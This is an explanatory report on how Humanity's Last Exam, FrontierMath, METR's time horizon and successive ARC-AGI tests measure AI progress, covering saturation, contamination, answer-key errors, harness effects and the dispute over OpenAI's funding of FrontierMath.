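# Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and METR's time horizon as measures of AI progress

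## Why use very hard exams or trend lines instead of renewing the test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and the score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right. AI benchmarks tend to be useful only for a short time. Systems improve until the best of them get nearly everything right and their scores bunch together, and researchers then have to find something else to measure.

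Three measures that appeared from late 2024 onwards were meant to last longer. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions from specialists in many academic fields, and FrontierMath contains several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, rates an AI system by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. The AI researcher François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, instead release a new version of their test as AI systems catch up with the old one.

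### How a benchmark wears out

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The usual example is MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It was once hard, but by the time Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wrote *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leading language models were scoring above 90%. At that level, a two-point gap between systems may come from chance or from mistakes in the answer key, and a much stronger system can gain only the last few points.

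Contamination is a separate problem that can spoil a test long before any system nears the top score. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and if test questions or answers leak into that text, a system can recall an answer it should have worked out. The common defence is to keep some problems private. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions so that a system that had memorised the published ones could be detected by its lower score on the private ones.

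Construct validity is whether a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. A perfect MMLU score would show command of textbook questions, but a reader might easily take it for general competence at work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that AI systems outperformed experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Making exam questions harder does not fix this mismatch between exam scores and competence at work.

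### A harder exam, or a scale with no top mark

The simplest remedy for saturation is to keep the exam and make it harder. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and the models that Phan and colleagues tested scored between 2.7% and 13.4% when the exam was published. On FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). The best systems at the time scored above 90% on older mathematics tests.

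Phan and colleagues hoped for a "common reference point" for scientists and policymakers, and Besiroglu and colleagues for a standardised measure of progress. If the questions, answer key and marking stay the same, scores from 2024 and 2026 can be compared directly. Both teams also chose questions that a computer can mark, so the results don't depend on a human judge's taste.

Expert-level questions delay saturation, though not all the test makers expected a long delay. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, within a year of publication. A very hard test can also be uninformative at first, because if every system scores near zero, it separates them no better than a saturated test does. Phan and colleagues warned against reading small movements near zero as progress. In line with this, Besiroglu and colleagues expected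 FrontierMath to become more valuable as systems advanced.

METR's researchers objected that most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so each is informative for only a short stretch of AI history. Their remedy was to measure tasks by how long they take people. This unit has no such limit, since a task can take a person four seconds or four months. It also has meaning outside the test, so a manager can learn more from "can do tasks that take an expert an hour" than from "scores 64%". The supply of tasks can still run out, because someone has to write and time the long ones.

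None of the three makers argued that a hard exam or a trend line makes new tests unnecessary. Despite its title, Humanity's Last Exam claims only that it might be the last academic exam that models need, and describes itself as "far from the last benchmark for AI". Besiroglu and colleagues planned to add problems to FrontierMath while keeping its mix of topics and difficulty. METR presented its time horizon only as an aid to forecasting.

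### The case for a new test each time

Chollet set out the other approach in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unfamiliar tasks. On this definition, skill at any known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training on similar tasks. Similarly, a student who has drilled on a thousand past papers will do well on the next one, but the mark will reflect the drilling as much as the student's ability to learn. A fixed test therefore rewards preparation, and developers prepare for it more the longer it stays in use.

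The test that came with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only basic knowledge, such as what counts as an object. The test remained difficult for five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a winning score of about 20% in the first public contest, in 2020, and a best contest score of 53.5% in 2024. OpenAI then introduced o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

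ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used harder rules, so a person needs about 300 seconds to solve a puzzle instead of 30. As of December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The foundation suspects that preparation accounts for part of this rise, even though the official test puzzles were private. A developer can have a model generate and solve puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions by program, and train the model on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The model is then trained on puzzles very similar to all the test questions, even though none of those questions leaked. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had given it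 the code or named the test. That is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data, but nobody outside Google can tell from one trace how many points it added.

The foundation concludes from this that the gap between AI and human learning is "definitionally a moving target", and that the test has to change with it. This is a strong argument against reading an exam score as a measure of general intelligence. It is weaker against Humanity's Last Exam, because that paper calls its test a focused measure of technical knowledge and reasoning. The paper also says that a high score would not by itself indicate artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can learn whatever a person can.

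Renewing a test also breaks the series of scores, because there is no obvious way to draw a trend line through results from different versions. ARC Prize, for example, lists GPT-5.6 at 97.5% on the first version of its test, 92.5% on the second and 7.8% on the third.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

The third version replaced static puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out what the game is and how to win by playing it. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers made these unlike the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

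AI systems score higher when they complete a level in fewer actions. A system earns (*h*/*a*)² for each level, where *a* is the number of actions it takes and *h* is the human baseline, the median among the testers who completed the level. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. A system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the final score is the average over all games.

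"Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," ARC Prize (2026) announced when it launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an ordinary person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

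AI scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model, sends back its moves and controls what the model remembers. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes.

The best launch score on that standard setup in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% later that month, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz gave 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New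 Bazooka* (2026).

Scores have risen faster with adapted setups. In July, OpenAI's engineers noticed that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record when it grew long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize then built a second official harness along these lines, the Provider Adapter, and GPT-6 Astra used it to score 99.9% on private games in September. Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, also with the adapter.

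People disagree about whether scores from the standard setup or from custom harnesses deserve more weight. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended the single standard setup as the fair way to compare models. ARC Prize had reason to distrust custom harnesses, which let human preparation raise a model's score. In its own trials, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

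OpenAI's settings, however, contain no advice about the games, and any developer can switch them on. The scores they produce therefore look like fair evidence of what these models can do, but comparing models from different companies still requires the common setup.

ARC Prize largely accepted the result. Its staff had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, but with the adapter GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize did not address whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games, a doubt raised by its own theory. It said that it was not calling the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the world mostly does not. It also said that it was considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems improving themselves. The first version of the test lasted about five years, but the third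 lasted less than six months on the adapted setup, so new versions are now needed much sooner.

### Launches and timelines

AI companies use such scores as headline evidence when they release a model. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of an AGI era based on its 99.9% score, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The widely shared comparison set this figure beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. With both models on the standard setup, the jump was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field's claims, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but denied that it proved AGI.

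Fixed exams can have the same problem. OpenAI's launch post first listed a FrontierMath score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, then 78%, then 83%, TNW reported, citing *Fortune*'s comparison of archived copies. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call re-running tests until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less critical, saying that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. On either view, an exam is a stable measure only if the tester keeps both the questions and the setup fixed.

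Forecasters who want dates can use an exam to estimate when scores will pass some threshold, as Phan and colleagues did for 50%, but the scale stops at 100%. They can keep extrapolating a time horizon because it has no upper limit. If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. Going from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at the seven-month doubling time METR found in March 2025.

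METR pointed out that even a tenfold error in measuring the horizon would shift such a forecast by only about two years, or 3.3 doublings. The forecast is more sensitive to which years are included in the trend. When METR's researchers used only data from 2024 and 2025, the predicted date for AI to complete month-long tasks was about two and a half years earlier.

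## What does Humanity's Last Exam test, and how far can its scores be trusted?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions covering more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, biology and medicine for 11%, and computer science for 10%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the exam in January 2025, and *Nature* published their peer-reviewed paper on it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in 2026.

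In the original preprint, Phan and colleagues called HLE the "final closed-ended academic benchmark" of its kind. A closed-ended question has a single short answer. The word "final" makes sense if the questions are already at the limit of what specialists know, because nobody could then write a much harder exam of the same type.

The organisers dropped that word for *Nature* and called HLE an "expert-level" benchmark instead. They also dropped their remark about HLE being the last academic exam that models need to take, and their forecast that models could pass 50% by the end of 2025. They write in the *Nature* paper that they hope HLE will speed up a move to tests of "more dynamic and open-ended AI capabilities".

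### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

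About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number or a name. About 14% of all questions require understanding an image. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

Contributors first had to try each question on leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check.

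Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the questions, which left about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set. According to Scale AI's results page, this produced 2,700 public questions and a private set that the organisers did not share with the public or AI developers.

The organisers knew that errors remained, and Scale AI offered payment to people who reported major ones after the release. The organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. If a model answered a question correctly with a search tool but wrongly without one, a person checked whether to remove it. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve pool and fixed the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025. Models scored about the same before and after these changes.

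OpenAI's language model o3-mini marks the answers by comparing each one with the key. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction for a decimal.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. Models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The root-mean-square calibration error groups answers with similar stated confidence and takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the square root of the average squared gap, with larger groups counting for more. It is zero if accuracy matches stated confidence at every level, so that, for example, half of the answers given with 50% confidence are correct. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with a calibration error of 89%, so it usually gave confidence close to 100% for answers that the key marked wrong.

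### Scores from January 2025 to early 2026

The first scores were low partly because the organisers had thrown out the questions that models could answer. The *Nature* paper lists five models from the time of the launch. Four of them had been used to filter the questions, and they scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. They scored above zero because a model's answers vary from run to run, so it can solve a question that it failed during filtering. The fifth, DeepSeek R1, was not used in the filtering but still scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions, so the exam was hard for that generation of models in general. The table omits the model that got the preprint's top score of 13.4%.

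OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25.3% in August 2025, with a calibration error of 50%. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the text-only questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 40.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 39.0%. If Gemini's score is typical of the best models of 2025, they fell somewhat short of the 50% that the preprint had described as plausible.

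Neither team mentions giving the models search or code tools, so these are best read as scores without tools. Scores with tools belong in a separate series, because a model that can search may look up a fact that another has to know or work out, and may even find the published answer key. The organisers used the search models of early 2025 to screen out easily searchable questions, but a better search system could find answers that those models missed.

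Memorisation could also raise the scores of models tested without tools, because the questions and answers have been public since the launch. The *Nature* paper lists later models separately for this reason. The organisers kept a private set of questions to detect memorisation, but Scale AI's results page still had no scores for that set in August 2025.

### How the filter concentrates wrong answers

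Rejecting every question that a model answers correctly can also let faulty questions through. If the answer key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter as if it were hard.

Suppose contributors write 100 questions, 5 of which have wrong answer keys. The models correctly answer 90% of the other 95 and never match a wrong key. Before any expert review, the filter removes 85.5 of the sound questions on average and keeps 9.5, but it keeps all 5 faulty ones. Of the 14.5 questions expected to survive, 5 are faulty, so the filter has raised the error rate from 5% to about 34%.

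In general, if a share *e* of the answer keys is wrong and models solve a share *s* of the sound questions, the share of surviving questions with wrong keys is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)). With the same 5% of keys wrong at the start, that share is under 10% if models solve half of the sound questions, but 84% if they solve 99%. The problem gets worse as models improve, so a successor exam built this way will need a more careful check of its answer key.

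Expert review can remove faulty questions, but HLE's reviewers were not required to check every solution in full. The prizes didn't help either, because contributors could earn money only with questions the models got wrong, and models are almost always marked wrong when the answer key contains an honest mistake.

### Audits of the answer key

The organisers checked two samples of 200 questions before the release. Students from leading US universities solved the questions in full, and the organisers, question writers and auditors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers looked for similar faults across the exam and removed or revised those questions. They estimated the remaining rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%, which would be about 385 questions in the whole exam. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

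FutureHouse, a research lab, reported a much higher figure for biology and chemistry in 2025. It used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the answers against published literature and found about 29% incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article also noted that HLE's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of the exam, so this rate can't be applied to the whole exam.

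The organisers replied in the *Nature* paper with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. That figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they said was close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed.

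They also argued that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders can't easily check them in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions call for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers had looked for a source that proved one answer right.

The point about needing several reviewers is a good one, but the other two are harder to accept because the paper's summary says that each question has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the contributor has seen the evidence, an answer marked wrong may be a mistake, or may just differ from one specialist's view. An 18% disagreement rate is still large compared with the gaps between leading models.

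### Corrected versions

FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution. Several models attempted each question eight times to show where their answers differed from the answer key, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

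These counts make the exam look like a worse test than it is, because many revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the questions where the team changed the wording or the answer.

| Model | All, original (%) | All, corrected (%) | Changed questions, original (%) | Changed questions, corrected (%) |
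|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones. Since the other questions stayed the same, this implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only exam had a fault in the wording or the answer. The faults extended well beyond biology and chemistry. Of the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 37% had a wrong answer.

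The corrections also reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions from 63% to 28%, so much of its apparent overconfidence there came from mistakes in the exam.

The corrected scores also have weaknesses. Model answers helped identify suspect answer keys, so errors that lowered the models' scores were easier to find than errors that raised them. Alibaba also makes Qwen, one of the models compared, although Qwen gained about as much as the other models. The gains in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to about one point.

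Some corrections are open to argument too. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original answer was below 1, because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences between the two runs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original from experience.

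Even so, the models rank in the same order with either answer key, apart from one tie. In early 2026 the original exam could therefore still show which of these models was better, though it understated their accuracy. Ranking models becomes harder as scores rise. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 85%, and the exam is saturated there. The organisers acknowledge such a ceiling and plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models begin to reach it.

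Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, already replaced HLE in its main index in October with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test. Scores on the new set don't continue the old series, so correcting the exam has made it harder to compare new results with earlier ones, and that comparability was the main argument for a fixed test.

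### The organisers' interests

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit and Scale AI is a data company, according to the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* on systems-analysis.ru. Together they paid for HLE, ran the submission site and provided the resources for review. Scale AI also recruited reviewers from its Outlier platform. In *Nature*, the authors declared no competing interests, although the long list of contributors includes people at Google, Microsoft and the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

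None of this shows that a commercial interest influenced the questions or the scores. But the organisations that built the exam also estimated its error rate and judged the outside criticism, which is a more practical concern. The checks by FutureHouse and Alibaba are therefore valuable, even though Alibaba has an interest of its own.

### What a high score would show

According to the *Nature* paper, high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a system can do research independently. This limit is right, because HLE gives a model questions that other people have already chosen and answered. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, often without knowing whether it has an answer, and then judge the result without an answer key.

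The total score also mixes different abilities. Some questions need a long derivation and others need one obscure fact, so two models with the same score may be good at different things. HLE-Diamond at least sets the proportions, with half its questions on reasoning and half on knowledge. Scores are also hard to compare with human performance, because the "expert" standard is the combined knowledge of nearly 1,000 contributors, and a single expert, such as a chemistry professor, would presumably get most of the questions wrong.

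A high score is also limited evidence of general intelligence, because a system can answer specialist questions and still fail easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of the same task. Most wrong answers came from misreading images, so the result is better evidence of weak vision than of weak reasoning.

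There is now more direct evidence of AI's research ability than any exam score. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Such a result shows that AI can contribute to new mathematics, whatever the same system would score on Humanity's Last Exam.

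## Did holding problems back protect FrontierMath?

Epoch AI released only a few sample problems from FrontierMath and kept the rest private, whereas most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were published. This guarded against ordinary leaks, but OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of it. Secrecy also meant that few people could check the mathematics, and in June 2026 Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of the problems.

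### Problems with answers a computer can check

More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first version, including winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics. Besiroglu and colleagues required each problem to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check, such as an exact integer or a matrix. The writers chose large numbers or complicated objects as answers to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. Models can run Python code while they work.

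Epoch sorted the first 300 problems into three tiers. Tier 1 problems are about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 problems suit advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 problems resemble exploratory research early in a doctorate, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Epoch added the 50 problems of Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically by spending several weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer.

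One public problem is to find a prime number *p* for which a certain sequence of integers is continuous in the "*p*-adic" sense. Two integers are *p*-adically close if a high power of *p* divides their difference. The sequence is continuous if terms in close positions always have close values.

A simpler sequence, 4ⁿ (1, 4, 16, 64, ...), shows the idea. With *p* = 3, the terms at positions 0 and 3 differ by 63, a multiple of 9. Positions 0 and 9 count as closer, and their terms differ by 262,143, a multiple of 27. This pattern continues, so 3 works. With *p* = 5, it fails immediately because 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 is not a multiple of 5, and it also fails at positions 25, 125 and beyond. 3 works and 5 does not because 4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 but not when divided by 5.

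In the FrontierMath problem, a formula computes each term from earlier ones. A solver can turn that formula into a polynomial whose roots have the same role as the 4 in 4ⁿ, then look for a prime *p* that makes every root behave like 1. If the formula uses *d* earlier terms, the polynomial's coefficients must leave the same remainders as those of (*x* − 1)ᵈ when divided by *p*, so *p* must divide the difference between each pair of corresponding coefficients.

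A computer can grade the resulting prime instantly. But a model could skip the theory, compute many terms for one prime after another, and submit the first prime that seems to fit. The answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

A former olympiad medallist objected to this format in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay. OpenAI had reported that its small model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath, but the writer knew of no recent International Mathematical Olympiad problem it could solve. Olympiad problems require proofs, and the writer suspected that many FrontierMath problems took more calculation than creativity. AI systems have since become far better at proofs, but a FrontierMath score still doesn't measure that skill directly.

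Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives a rough human comparison from a contest at MIT. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer problems than all the teams combined.

### Hidden from the public, or hidden from OpenAI

"Held-out" here can mean hidden from the public or hidden from OpenAI. Epoch hides nearly all the problems from the public, but it hides far fewer problems or solutions from OpenAI, the only AI company with access to the rest. The table combines the access terms in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* with the public counts in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Both sets of figures predate the June 2026 revision.

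| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public problems | 10 | 2 |
| Problems hidden from the public | 290 | 48 |
| Of these, OpenAI has problem and solution | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI has the problem only | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |

OpenAI had every question in Tiers 1–3, and Epoch withheld only the solutions to 53 of them. Epoch withheld whole problems from OpenAI only in Tier 4. After the revision, 285 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4 remained hidden from the public.

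### The dispute over OpenAI's funding

The first version of the FrontierMath paper, in November 2024, did not mention OpenAI. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only before OpenAI launched its o3 model.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, but had not yet explained who owned the problems or who could read them.

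Complaints followed in January. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed only Epoch would use them, according to a forum post that The Decoder cited. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and urged people to examine OpenAI's next release closely.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. He also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, and this one covered only training. A developer could keep the promise and still run every new version of a model on the problems, then choose the version that scored best.

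Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing to withhold. Epoch could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly from the start. It also acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, which makes its earlier silence harder to excuse.

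### What the hold-out could detect

Like the private questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the hold-out can reveal memorisation if a model scores lower on it than on the other problems. Epoch couldn't run this check when OpenAI announced o3, because the hold-out wasn't ready. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

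Epoch later published such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. In Tiers 1–3 the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate advantage from OpenAI's access. The ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

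The comparison also doesn't detect preparation that helps equally on both groups. OpenAI had the questions for the whole Tiers 1–3 hold-out, so its staff or its models could have worked out the missing solutions. Training on similar problems would also raise both scores. Testing exposes the problems as well, because Epoch has to send them to whoever runs the model. Because of this exposure, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through an outside hosting company.

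A competitor's results are stronger evidence that OpenAI's access did not cause the overall rise in scores. Anthropic had no such access, but its Claude Fable 5 led the revised test in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Access may have raised the scores of OpenAI's models by a few points, but it can't explain the rise in the field's best scores from 2% to nearly 90%.

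### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). In its own test, OpenAI had used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a more powerful harness or given the model more computing time.

The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested an early version of o3, said the released version was a different model tuned for chat, and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

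The choice of problems can't easily explain the whole gap. The released model solved 10% of 290 problems, or 29. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, it would have scored only 16% on that set. Computing time probably mattered more. Epoch measured 11% for o3-mini, while OpenAI had reported 32%, and Glazer said that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But the 25% score came from a system that customers could not use, and readers of the launch announcement had no way to know that.

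### The errors that secrecy concealed

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained an error. But OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing its models, 量子位 reported, and Epoch began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them. By May 2026 the audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

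Epoch released the revised test on 12 June. Epoch had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and left 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

Errors had already appeared in the public sample problems. In early 2025 the olympiad medallist noticed that the first sample, about a conjecture on prime numbers, made no sense as written. It had been online for four months. Its author conceded the mistake, but thought that models had interpreted the problem as intended. In January 2026 Epoch corrected another public problem, after several models had answered the faulty version correctly and been marked wrong. These errors had lasted for months in the few problems anyone could read, which suggested that there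 were more among the hundreds kept private from almost everyone. The access that contributors had objected to seems to have helped reveal the errors.

Wrong answers in the answer key limit the top score, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. If correct solutions had been marked wrong on every faulty problem, a perfect system would have scored about 57% on the old Tiers 1–3. The real limit was probably higher, since some faulty problems may still have been solvable. Even so, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the old version may have been much closer to the maximum than it looked. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated in October 2025 that over 30% of the test was beyond the models of the time. Some of those problems were presumably out of reach only because they were faulty.

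Models ranked in a similar order on the revised version, but all scored higher. The old test was therefore useful for comparing models but a poor measure of progress over time. The rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% to Claude Fable 5's 87% reflects both a better model and a better answer key. Epoch had also changed the conditions in November 2025, when it let models read and write ten times as much text per problem because they kept reaching the old limit. It re-ran only some recent models under the new one.

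### Saturation, and the move to unsolved problems

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Models had solved only three of the problems across all attempts, and had relied on correct assumptions that they did not fully justify. Epoch suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

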